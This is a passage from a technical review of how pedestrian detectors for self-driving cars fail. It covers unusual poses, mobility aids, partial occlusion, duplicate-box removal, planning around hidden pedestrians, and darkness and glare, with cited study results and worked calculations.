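A simulator offers more control. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and varied the weather. Detection was consistently worse for children, while gender and skin tone made little difference. But the simulated children differed from adults in both size and proportions, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

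### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how pose affects neural networks by rendering detailed computer models of 30 objects, including a school bus and a traffic light, at random positions and rotations. Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier of the time, recognised the objects easily in their usual poses, but it named the typical object correctly in only 3% of the random ones. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer to a wrong one. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

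Adding such poses to the training images didn't help much, because the network still failed on other objects of the same class. However, many of the random poses, such as an upside-down bus, are very rare on a road. All 30 objects were rigid, and none was a person.

More recent models do better with unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and networks 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated, and asked them to choose between two names. On the rotated objects, people with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model for text and images, scored 97.7%. So neural networks don't inherently struggle with unusual poses. But finding a person in a street many times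 a second is much harder than choosing between two names for one object on a blank background.

### Is the problem size, posture or rarity?

A kneeling worker is shorter in the image than a standing one, and also rarer in training images. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, separated the effect of height in the image from the other effects of pose. They work on robots for building sites, where people often kneel and bend. They rendered 200 construction scenes twice, first with standing figures and then with the same figures in poses copied from images of real people, keeping the camera, light and positions fixed. Their detector was a small YOLO model further trained on 200 construction images.

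The detector found 55% of the 968 standing figures, and about 17 points fewer once the figures changed pose. Among 130 figures that weren't crowded together or cut off by the edge of the image, the gap was 29 points. It fell to 18 points when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height in pixels as the posed ones, and to 25 when they enlarged the posed figures instead. Height in the image explains roughly 5 to 11 of the 29 points, so most of the gap comes from something else. These numbers are imprecise because they come from only 130 figures, and a detector with so little specialised training may be unusually sensitive to posture. A second detector, with no training on construction images, showed the same pattern across all 968 figures but gave no clear result on the smaller group.

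The remaining gap could come from the outline or from a lack of similar examples in training. An experiment in search and rescue isolates the second cause. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, with a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They trained ten detectors on all the poses, then again without the people lying down, and tested both versions on the same data. The table gives average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 100, for four of the detectors.

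| Detector and sensors | Lying: full training | Lying: none in training | Walking: full training | Walking: no lying people in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND (lidar) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 23.8 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| BEVFusion (lidar, colour) | 22.3 | 0.2 | 62.6 | 71.0 |
| PaintFusion (all three) | 18.4 | 0.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

None of the ten detectors scored above 0.3 on people lying down after training without examples of them. The people in the test were the same size as before, so the change in training data must have caused the large drop. Overall scores mostly fell by only a few points, and one rose slightly, so an average could easily hide that a detector had stopped recognising people on the ground.

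Scores for lying people stayed low even after training on them. One reason may be that the lidar gets few returns from them. At 20 m its beams are about 24 cm apart vertically and 12 cm apart horizontally, so roughly 28 hit a standing adult but only about five hit an adult lying end-on. The scoring, which applies the 50% overlap rule to volumes instead of areas, is also harsher for flat bodies. A box 0.3 m tall that is placed 10 cm too high only just passes, even if it is otherwise perfect, while the same error for a standing adult leaves an overlap of 89%. The detector may therefore have found some of the lying people but placed their boxes too inaccurately to count.

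CenterPoint scored only 21.9 for standing people, slightly less than for lying people, so the scores probably also reflect differences in where and how the researchers recorded each group.

Filtering can also make some poses rare in the training data after the images have been recorded. Agarwal and colleagues examined an automatic process that finds people in site images, estimates the positions of their joints and discards uncertain estimates. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up 2.2% of those it kept. Four checks suggested that such people passed the filter at only 26 to 66% of the rate for everyone else, although the checks can also misjudge posture. The process also assumed that the direction from ankles to pelvis points upwards, which can be wrong when someone kneels or bends over. The researchers recommend keeping a good bounding box for training the detector even when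 the joint estimate is poor. Otherwise the training data loses the people who are hardest to analyse.

### Wheelchairs, bicycles and coats

Someone in a wheelchair has a lower, wider outline than someone standing, and the wheels may hide part of the legs. Detectors can learn this outline well. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on images of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. The detector with the best overall score, YOLOX, had an average precision of 88.9 out of 100 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66.2 for pedestrians without aids and 16.2 for people with canes.

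The score for canes was low mostly because the detectors often mixed up people with canes and ordinary pedestrians. This mistake would matter little for a car that brakes for both, though the car might expect a person with a cane to walk faster than they do. The high score for wheelchairs may not carry over to public roads, because the volunteers were graduate students who shared three wheelchairs, and the camera stood on a pole 4 m high, well above a normal car's camera.

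Wheelchairs on the street differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and the user or accessories may hide distinctive parts, as Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. Existing data sets label only whether a wheelchair is present, so researchers can't use them to find out which designs a detector tends to miss.

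Bicycles and prams make it harder to define where the person ends. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian by Czarnecki and Salay's definition, but a 1.8 m bicycle seen from the side at 20 m is 150 pixels wide, more than three times as wide as the person. If the detector draws one box around both and the annotator has drawn one around the person alone, the boxes overlap by about 28%. The benchmark then counts a miss and a false alarm, even though the car would have had something to brake for. If the detector labels the person a cyclist instead, prediction software may predict the wrong speed.

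Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people with bent arms less often. Bent arms often mean that someone is holding a phone, carrying a bag or pushing a cart, so carrying something doesn't necessarily make a person harder to detect. An umbrella is different because it can cover the head and shoulders, and a canopy 1 m wide is twice as wide as the body beneath it. A long coat hides the knees and closes the gap between the legs, which might have the same effect as standing with the legs together. A bulky costume can hide the outline of the limbs.

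Toyota's manual warns about oversized clothes, but street images seldom show the same person in two outfits, so it is hard to measure from them how much such clothes matter. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* raises the question of clothing but had no data to answer it. Simulated scenes could show the same person in different clothes. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced one set of standing figures with another in the same positions, the share their detector found rose by 17 points, as large a change as the one from posture. But because they replaced the whole figure, the result doesn't show how much of the change came from clothing.

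## What happens when part or all of a pedestrian is hidden?

An umbrella, a parked car, a hedge or another pedestrian can hide part of a pedestrian. Engineers call this occlusion, and it is common on city streets. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of the Caltech street videos in which more than 70% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden at some point.

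An object, or in a crowd often another person, can block part of a pedestrian from view. The edge of the image can also cut off someone very near the car. With the camera from the earlier distance table, a pedestrian 2 m to one side leaves the picture when they are about 3.5 m ahead. A pedestrian may also be completely hidden, for example behind a van. A better detector can find more partly visible people, but it can't find someone who isn't in the data.

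### How partial hiding leads to a miss

Suppose a 1.7 m woman stands 20 m from the camera, just behind a car bonnet 1 m high. Without the bonnet, she would be 141 pixels tall in the image. The bonnet hides the lower 83 pixels, so the detector can use only her head, shoulders and chest.

The bonnet also adds misleading data. Many detectors learn to draw a box around the whole person, including hidden parts, and almost 60% of this box now shows a car. In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) say that detectors miss people behind objects partly because the objects' features interfere with detection.

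If only a pedestrian's head is visible, the software has to estimate where her feet are. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector may still give a high score for having found a person. That score doesn't reflect how badly the box around her fits, which causes problems when the software removes duplicate boxes.

Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It measures overlap as benchmarks do. For two boxes of the same size and width $w$, one of them a distance $d$ to the side of the other, the overlap is

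$$\frac{w - d}{w + d}$$

A standing adult at 20 m is about 42 pixels wide, so the overlap of two such boxes reaches 0.5 when they are 14 pixels apart, or 17 cm on the street. When two friends cross the road side by side, one is almost directly behind the other as seen from the car, and their boxes may well be closer than that. The software can't distinguish a second friend from a duplicate detection, so it deletes the second friend's box.

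Huang and colleagues calculated how many people non-maximum suppression would remove even if the detector were perfect. They gave an exact box to each of the 99,481 people labelled in the validation images of CrowdHuman, a collection of photographs of crowds. With an overlap limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression kept only 90,232 of them. Raising the limit to 0.7 cut the loss from 9% to about 1%, but with a real detector the higher limit left about 50,000 surplus boxes.

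Their own detector predicts two boxes per person, one for the whole body and one for the visible part, and compares the visible parts to find duplicates. For one pair of people, the full boxes overlap by 0.63 and the visible ones by only 0.18. Removing duplicates this way raised the share of people found from 88.6% to 93.3%. The log-average miss rate improved much less, from 44.2% to 43.4%, probably because many of the recovered boxes had low scores.

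A detector can locate many people and then fail to report them. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, left a detector unchanged and trained new software to choose which of its boxes to report. On 319 crowded images, the standard output matched 5,684 of 7,246 people. The new selection matched 6,004, with almost the same number of unmatched boxes. It added 430 people but lost 110 whom the standard output had found.

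*CrowdQuery* (2025) describes a trend toward detectors that learn to produce a single box per person, without a separate step to remove duplicates (non-maximum suppression). In *Order Matters* (2026), one such design raised average precision on the CrowdHuman dataset by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while adding non-maximum suppression to the original detectors changed it by at most 0.3 points.

When a pedestrian is hidden behind a friend, failing to detect the hidden one may not matter if the car is already braking for the friend, but it does matter if the friend stops at the kerb and the hidden pedestrian keeps walking.

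### How hidden is "heavily occluded"?

Data sets measure occlusion in different ways. In KITTI, a widely used German set of driving data, annotators choose between "fully visible", "partly occluded", "largely occluded" and "unknown". Other data sets use percentages, which Gilroy and colleagues compare:

| Data set | Middle category | Most severe category |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1–35% hidden | 35–80% hidden |
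| CityPersons | up to 35% | 35–75% |
| EuroCity Persons | 40–80% | over 80% |

A person who is 60% hidden is therefore in the most severe category in CityPersons but only the middle one in EuroCity Persons. Researchers even use different limits for the same images. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) defines "heavy" occlusion in CityPersons as 35 to 80% hidden, which includes 733 of the 2,312 pedestrians tested. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) sets no upper limit.

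Occlusion percentages depend on how they are measured. CityPersons annotators draw a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, guessing either end if it is hidden. Software turns the line into a box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, then compares the box's area with the area of a second box around the visible part. This works for someone partly behind a wall. But if a lamp post covers the middle of a person and leaves both sides visible, the second box still spans the whole body, and the person counts as fully visible.

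Gilroy and colleagues instead estimate how much of the body's surface is visible. Their software locates the joints, checks which ones are hidden, and adds up the visible parts using a version of the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. In the original rule, each leg makes up 18% of the body's surface. A wall that hides someone up to the hips therefore covers 36% of their body surface, but about half of their bounding box.

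Scores from different data sets are therefore not directly comparable, but within one data set the effect of occlusion is clear. Feifel and colleagues collected published log-average miss rates for CityPersons, including these:

| Detector | Up to 10% hidden | 10–35% hidden | Over 35% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |

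Hiding up to a third of a person worsens these detectors' scores by two or three points, and hiding more worsens them by around 40. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons includes only people who are at most 35% hidden, so it leaves out the range where detection becomes much harder. F2DNet, a detector from 2022, had a miss rate of 8.7% on that subset and 32.6% on heavily hidden people.

### From half hidden to almost invisible

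Broad categories can't show where detection fails between 35 and 100% hidden. To measure this more finely, Gilroy and colleagues collected 724 images containing 820 pedestrians, from fully visible to 99% hidden, with at least 55 pedestrians in each band of ten percentage points. Some of the obstacles were in the original scenes, and the researchers pasted in others. They tested seven detectors whose designs date from 2015 to 2019, all trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

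The share of people detected generally began to fall significantly once more than half of the body was hidden, but the RetinaNet detector got worse once about 30% was hidden. CenterNet had the highest average precision for people up to 80% hidden, and Mask R-CNN had the highest for people more than 80% hidden.

Two versions of SSD, a fast detector, found the most people when occlusion was high, but they also produced about 100 times as many false boxes as some slower detectors. In one image, SSD drew 84 boxes, and the only correct one had a confidence of 22%. Faster R-CNN drew four boxes in the same image, including a correct one at 88%. A car that discarded boxes below 50% confidence would lose SSD's correct box.

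Gilroy and colleagues also compared people with visible heads to people with hidden heads. The performance of the three detectors they tested fell in much the same way for both groups. With only 252 hidden heads spread over ten bands, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the much larger EuroCity Persons data, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hidden hips, knees and ankles raised miss rates more than a hidden head or upper body.

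More recent detectors still do worse on hidden people. In *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), a YOLOv8 detector trained on KITTI missed 3% of visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. The researchers also tried three common remedies. Covering parts of the training images raised average precision on difficult KITTI cases by about four points but didn't help on CityPersons. Adding estimated depth made the results worse. So did adding a mechanism meant to focus on visible parts, though they tested that mechanism in only one training run per version.

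Wang and colleagues tested small, fast detectors, including several from the past two years, which found 50 to 53% of the labelled people in CityPersons and 66 to 71% in CrowdHuman. These low figures reflect image size as well as occlusion, because the researchers shrank the images to 640 pixels across. A CityPersons image is 2,048 pixels wide, so someone 100 pixels tall shrinks to about 31. The researchers' own design lowers a box's score when its position is uncertain and makes two other changes. It raised the share of people found in CityPersons from 51.3% to 52.9%.

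### Which misses would matter to a car?

The log-average miss rate does not account for where people are, so Feifel and colleagues sorted the pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set by what hides them and how large they appear. They presented this work at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022 and posted the paper to arXiv in November 2025.

The software uses images in which every pixel carries a label such as "car", "vegetation" or "person". It first picks out people whose pixels fill less than 60% of the box around them, then checks whether objects or other people take up the rest.

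| Category | Who belongs to it | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental occlusion | People behind objects, or cropped by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | People behind other pedestrians | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | People behind both | 130 |
| Foreground | Clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible people who appear smaller | 1,269 |

The limit of 190 pixels comes from a braking calculation:

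$$d = d_s + d_v + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + v\,t$$

Here $d_s$ is a margin of 2 m, $d_v$ is the 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car, $\mu$ is a friction coefficient of 0.3, as on a slippery road, and $t$ is 0.4 seconds of processing. At 30 km/h, the car travels 4 m during processing and 12 m while braking, both rounded up, so the total with $d_s$ and $d_v$ is 22 m. A 1.7 m person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in these images.

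Feifel and colleagues trained four detector designs eleven times each. Average log-average miss rates were 9.1 to 11.6% on the reasonable subset, 9.0 to 12.4% in the background and 3.8 to 5.2% in the foreground. The design with the worst overall average had the second-best average in the foreground, although the margins of error overlap. A detector chosen for its overall score may therefore be the one that is best at finding distant people.

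At a very low confidence threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors found every foreground pedestrian, and the other seven each missed one. But to miss so few, even the best detector needed a threshold at which it drew about one box with no pedestrian nearby for every two images.

These encouraging results exclude anyone who is substantially hidden, however close. A child half behind a parked car 10 m ahead is classed under environmental occlusion, and Feifel and colleagues call only the foreground group "safety-critical". They give no separate miss rates for the three hidden groups.

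### When two distance estimates disagree

If planning software knew that a detected person was partly hidden, it could allow for a larger error in the person's position or slow the car. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a way to get this information from a single camera without training on occlusion labels. Their method compares two estimates of distance:

1. The first estimate comes from the height of the box, using the formula $Z = fH/h$ and an assumed body height. As long as the detector draws a full-length box, hiding the person's legs barely changes this estimate.
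2. The second comes from a neural network that estimates the distance of every pixel. The software takes the nearest point inside the box. If a parked car hides the person's legs, that point is on the car, so the estimate is too short.

In one KITTI image, the estimated distance to a visible pedestrian is 10.5 m based on height and 10.7 m based on depth. For a partly hidden pedestrian, the height-based estimate is 20.8 m and the depth-based estimate is 13.6 m, about a third less.

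The ratio of the two estimates is $d_{\min} h / (fH)$, where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest point in the box. Because $f$ and $H$ are the same for every box, the software can rank people by $d_{\min} h$ alone. People with the lowest values are the most likely to be hidden.

Given one visible and one heavily hidden pedestrian from the KITTI test images, this score ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For partly hidden pedestrians, the figure is 78%. Hidden people in KITTI tend to be further away, so the researchers also compared people at similar distances, and the results for heavy occlusion stayed between 89% and 93%. In simulated scenes, where they could measure exactly how much of each person was visible, the score was right 82% of the time.

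The method can't help with people the detector misses. It also relies on people being of similar height. The researchers assume a height of 1.83 m, so a 1 m child in plain view at 20 m would seem to be about 37 m away. That gap is larger than the one for the hidden pedestrian in KITTI, so the software would probably flag the child as hidden. Someone crouching could also be flagged. The car would then probably be more cautious than necessary, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

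Onyenweaku and colleagues haven't tested the method at night, in rain or in dense crowds. On a recording from a low robot on a real road, a version of the score did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The method is also slow. Calculating the score takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the depth network needed about six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

### A child behind a van

Suppose a child walks out from behind a parked van at 1.5 m/s. The side of the van is 1 m from the path of an approaching car, so the child is visible for 0.67 seconds before entering that path. A car travelling at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) covers 9 m in this time. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 12.8 m to stop, or about 18 m if the brakes take 0.4 seconds to act.

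The worst moment for the child to appear is when the car is 9 m away. If the car is closer, its front passes before the child reaches its path, and if it is further away, it has more room to brake. Better detection can't prevent this collision, because the car would need 12.8 m to stop even if the detector reported the child instantly and the brakes acted at once.

A lower speed can prevent it. Let $g$ be the gap between the van and the car's path, $u$ the child's speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. The car stops in time if

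$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\,\frac{g}{u}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{u} - t\right)$$

The table gives the highest safe speed for a delay of 0.4 seconds.

| Gap between van and car's path | Child walking at 1.5 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 13 km/h | none |
| 1.5 m | 30 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 2 m | 47 km/h | 13 km/h |

For a child who walks out, the car's safe speed more than doubles if it passes half a metre further from the van. Cutting the delay to 0.2 seconds would also help, raising the safe speed at a gap of 1 m from 13 to about 24 km/h. But with the original delay, a child who runs out across the same gap is in the car's path after 0.33 seconds, before the brakes have begun to act.

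Slowing down helps even when it can't prevent the collision. With a walking child, a gap of 1 m and a delay of 0.4 seconds, a car that starts at 48 km/h is doing about 41 km/h when it reaches the child, while one that starts at 30 km/h has slowed to about 22 km/h.

### Planning for people who may be there

When a pedestrian might be hidden, the car has to slow down before anyone appears. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) propose a planner that does this. They cite collisions between Waymo cars and road users hidden by larger vehicles, and 11 occasions in 2023 when safety drivers in Apple's test cars took over because of a blocked view.

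Every 0.2 seconds, the planner compares many possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and checks each one in two ways. The "hope" check uses the most likely future, in which visible traffic carries on as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" check covers every position that other road users, seen or unseen, could reach within set limits on speed and acceleration. The planner keeps a profile only if the car could still brake safely in all of these cases. It then chooses the remaining profile with the smoothest ride and the speed closest to the target.

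Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 14 m/s, with a stationary vehicle possibly hidden beyond it. The car's view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m near the top. They compared three versions of the planner:

- The version that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and couldn't stop in time.
- The version with a safety filter, which checks a finished plan and overrides it if necessary, braked hard near the crest whether or not a vehicle was there. When the road was clear, it then accelerated sharply until the filter stepped in again.
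- The full planner slowed down early and smoothly, and still stopped when there was a vehicle.

With maximum braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car can stop within 15 m only if it is travelling at about 11 m/s (41 km/h) or slower. This limit applies to all three versions, but the full planner allows for it sooner. The simulation used one lane and a hidden vehicle instead of a pedestrian, and it assumed perfect detection of everything in view.

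*OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a physical test in which one small wheeled robot approached a crossing while another came out from behind a wall. The first robot reacted too late and the two collided when its filter accounted only for visible obstacles. With a filter that allowed for hidden ones, it steered away from the wall before the other robot appeared. The filter's guarantee covers only the movements its designers specified.

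Pedestrians make these expectations hard to set. A child could be behind any parked van, and if the planner always assumed a running child and a gap of 1 m, no speed in the table above would be safe. If it assumed that everyone walks, the car could move, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a child who runs. Tracking hidden areas over time helps somewhat. If the car's sensors showed that the space behind the van was empty one second ago, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can have moved at most 1.5 m into it since. Other methods weigh the probability that someone is there, but Nyberg and colleagues note that those based on random sampling handle rare events poorly.

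Other drivers' behaviour can suggest that a pedestrian is hidden. If the car in the next lane brakes at a zebra crossing, someone may be walking in front of it. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses clues such as brake lights, nearby vegetation and crossings to predict whether a hidden pedestrian will be present 1.2 seconds (30 images) later. The researchers recorded 40 clips on Spanish roads and made 59 in a simulator. After training on the real clips, the system recognised 92% of the cases with a hidden pedestrian, and 81% of its warnings were correct.

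The test used only 17 clips. Hidden pedestrians appear in about a fifth of the images in the collection, but they are surely much rarer in ordinary driving. If they appeared in only 1% of images and the system made errors at the same rate, most of its warnings would be false. That might be acceptable if each warning only made the car slow down slightly, but not if it made the car brake hard.

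## What do darkness, backlight and glare do to a pedestrian's image?

A pedestrian in plain view can still be hard to detect if the camera receives too little light from her, or if she is about as bright as whatever is behind her. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so darkness mainly affects cameras.

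### How bright is a coat?

Cloth has a reflectance, which is the share of the arriving light that it scatters back. For a matte surface, the brightness is

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance, $E$ the arriving light in lux, and $L$ the brightness in candelas per square metre. The value of a camera pixel rises with this brightness and with the exposure time. In clear air, moving the camera away from a coat doesn't darken it in the image, because each pixel then covers a larger patch of cloth.

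On an unlit road, most of the light comes from the car's headlamps, and it weakens with the square of the distance. A person at 80 m gets one sixteenth as much light as a person at 20 m. The table assumes headlamps with an intensity of 16,000 candelas towards the person.

| | 20 m | 40 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the person | 40 lux | 10 lux | 2.5 lux |
| Brightness of dark cloth (reflects 4%) | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.032 |
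| Brightness of light cloth (reflects 60%) | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.48 |

Light cloth is 15 times as bright as dark cloth at the same distance, so the brightest case in the table, light cloth at 20 m, is 16 × 15 = 240 times as bright as the dimmest, dark cloth at 80 m. Dark cloth at 20 m is about as bright as light cloth at 80 m. The real range is often wider, because low beams point downwards and put less light on a distant pedestrian's chest than on her shoes.

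### Fitting the range into an image

An ordinary 8-bit image records brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the camera's exposure control sets the shutter time so that the light cloth at 20 m comes out at 240, the dark cloth at 80 m comes out at 1. A background a quarter darker than the dark cloth would come out at 0.75, which also rounds to 1, so the person could not be distinguished from it.

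With four times the exposure, the person has a value of 4 and the background 3, so they differ again. But the light cloth would now need a value of 960, and the camera records everything above 255 as 255, so any detail in the cloth is lost. Most cameras use finer steps for dark tones than for bright ones, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

A high-dynamic-range camera records a wider range of brightness, for example by combining a short exposure with a long one. A 16-bit image has 65,536 levels, and the same dark coat and background come out at about 257 and 193. Braun and colleagues used a 16-bit camera for EuroCity Persons to cope with night scenes and low sun shining straight into the lens.

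But more levels don't bring in more light. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number a pixel collects fluctuates by roughly the square root of the average. If a pixel on the light cloth collects 9,600 photons and one on its background collects 7,200, the difference is 2,400 and fluctuates by only about 130. For the dark cloth at 80 m, the counts are 40 and 30, so the difference is 10 and fluctuates by about 8.

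Combining many pixels helps a detector find a whole body in the dark, but noise may still hide an arm that is only two pixels wide. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise as much as the difference in brightness between the pedestrian and the background. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves.

### When a person matches the background

Detection depends more on contrast than on brightness. One common measure compares the brightness of the person, $L_p$, with that of the background, $L_b$:

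$$C = \frac{L_p - L_b}{L_b} = \frac{\rho_p E_p}{\rho_b E_b} - 1$$

If the same light reaches the person and the background, $E_p$ and $E_b$ cancel. A coat that reflects 4% of the light, in front of asphalt that reflects 8%, has a contrast of −0.5 whether the light is bright or dim. But at night, different lamps often light the person and the background.

Suppose a woman in a coat that reflects 10% of the light hitting it crosses the road 40 m ahead. The road behind her, under a street lamp, has a brightness of 0.1.

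| Position | Light on her coat | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the kerb, outside the beam | 1 lux | 0.03 | −0.7 |
| At the edge of the beam | 3.1 lux | 0.10 | 0 |
| In the beam | 10 lux | 0.32 | +2.2 |

As a pedestrian walks into the headlight beam, she changes from a dark figure on a lighter background to a light figure on a darker one. The change reverses when she walks out the far side. Dalal and Triggs's gradient detector ignored whether brightness rose or fell across an edge, so the reversal alone wouldn't have affected it. But partway through each change, her coat and the background are equally bright, which leaves no brightness edge to detect. Colour may still separate them, unless noise hides the difference.

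A pedestrian can also be brighter than the background in some places and darker in others. Low beams may light her legs while her head and shoulders stay dark against a street lamp's glow. Street lighting can reduce this problem. Kidd and Spivey cite US federal advice to provide 20 lux at crossings and to put the lamps at least 3 m before the crossing, so that the light falls on the side that approaching drivers see.

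### Shadows, low sun and wet roads

Daylight is plentiful but can be very uneven. Full sun provides about 100,000 lux and open shade perhaps a tenth of that. If the edge of a building's shadow falls across someone's waist, their coat is about ten times as bright above the line as below it. In the image, that line may well stand out more than the person's outline against the street.

When the sun is low behind a pedestrian, the camera faces her shaded side. An exposure short enough to avoid overexposing the sky reduces her to a silhouette, with no visible face or clothing details. Her outline may still be clear, but light scattered in the windscreen and lens spreads over the image and lowers the contrast. Suppose the sky behind her has a brightness of 3,000 and her shaded side 300, a contrast of −0.9. If scattered light adds 9,000 everywhere, the values become 12,000 and 9,300, and the contrast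 shrinks to about −0.2. Sun glare is one of the conditions covered by a US investigation of Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility.

Oncoming headlamps produce the same kind of veil at night. The closest available measurements are of cars rather than pedestrians. In *PaniCar* (2025), the detector Faster R-CNN missed a car with emergency lights on its roof in some images at both 3 m and 30 m.

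A wet road adds reflections. Dry asphalt scatters headlamp light in all directions, including back to the car, but a film of water reflects much of it forward, so the road ahead looks darker. Other lamps leave long bright streaks on the wet surface. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how reflections of the sun and street lamps hide lane markings. Such reflections could also hide a pedestrian's legs, although a darker road can make a well-lit coat stand out.

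Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, compared colour and short-wave infrared images of the same scenes. They selected 532 pairs in which the infrared image showed more. Where the sun glared on the windscreen, a detector found 33% of the labelled objects, most of which were cars, in colour and 72% in infrared. Where objects blended into the background, detection of people was affected most. Average precision for people was 0.14 in colour and 0.30 in infrared, compared with 0.61 and 0.67 for cars.

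Because of how Mehra and colleagues chose the pairs, these figures show how badly a colour image can fail but are weak evidence of how often it does. On their general test set, colour did better of the two for people, at 0.35 against 0.22. They also followed two vehicles through a tunnel. Colour did better at the dark entrance, then failed near the exit, where daylight saturated the image.

### Day and night scores

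Detectors do worse at night, but a lack of night images in training causes much of the gap. Braun and colleagues trained the same detector on day images, night images and a mixture, keeping the training sets equally small. These are the log-average miss rates for reasonably large and visible pedestrians:

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Night | 21.3% | 18.6% |
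| Day and night | 14.6% | 23.1% |

Training on night images closed about 15 points of the 19-point gap between the day-trained detector's day and night scores. The night-trained detector did worse by day than at night, so darkness alone can't explain the gap. Training on a mix of day and night images gave worse results at night than training on night images alone, probably because the mixed set was the same size and so contained fewer night images.

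Newer detectors show the same pattern at lower miss rates. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, tested a pedestrian detector from the Pedestron collection and the general-purpose detector YOLO26x on the EuroCity Persons dataset. Both had been trained on the dataset's daytime images. The researchers then trained them further on 4,000 real night images.

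| Detector and test | Reasonable | Small | Occluded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, day | 4% | 10% | 24% | 14% |
| Pedestron, night | 11% | 17% | 31% | 20% |
| Pedestron, night, after night training | 7% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| YOLO26x, day | 4% | 11% | 22% | 15% |
| YOLO26x, night | 10% | 17% | 36% | 19% |
| YOLO26x, night, after night training | 7% | 13% | 28% | 16% |

The miss rate for the easiest pedestrians was more than twice as high at night as during the day, and training on night images removed about half of the increase. The day and night images show different people and streets, so lighting may not account for the entire difference.

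### Making night images out of day images

Labelled night images are scarce, so George and colleagues used an image generator to repaint 4,266 labelled daytime images as night scenes, keeping the original boxes. The generator could paint over a distant pedestrian and leave a box around nothing. To prevent this, they ran a separate detector on the repainted images during training and raised the generator's error score whenever the people in the boxes had become hard to detect.

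Training on the repainted images alone cut Pedestron's miss rate for all pedestrians at night from 20% to 16%, and YOLO26x's from 19% to 18%. With about 850 real night images added, Pedestron reached 14%, the same as with all 4,000. Images from an older generator, InstructPix2Pix, raised Pedestron's miss rate to 37%, but the researchers hadn't adapted that generator to street scenes, so the comparison is a little unfair. The repainted images came from daytime scenes outside the detectors' original training set, so some of the gain may come from the extra scenes.

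### Letting a thermal camera do the labelling

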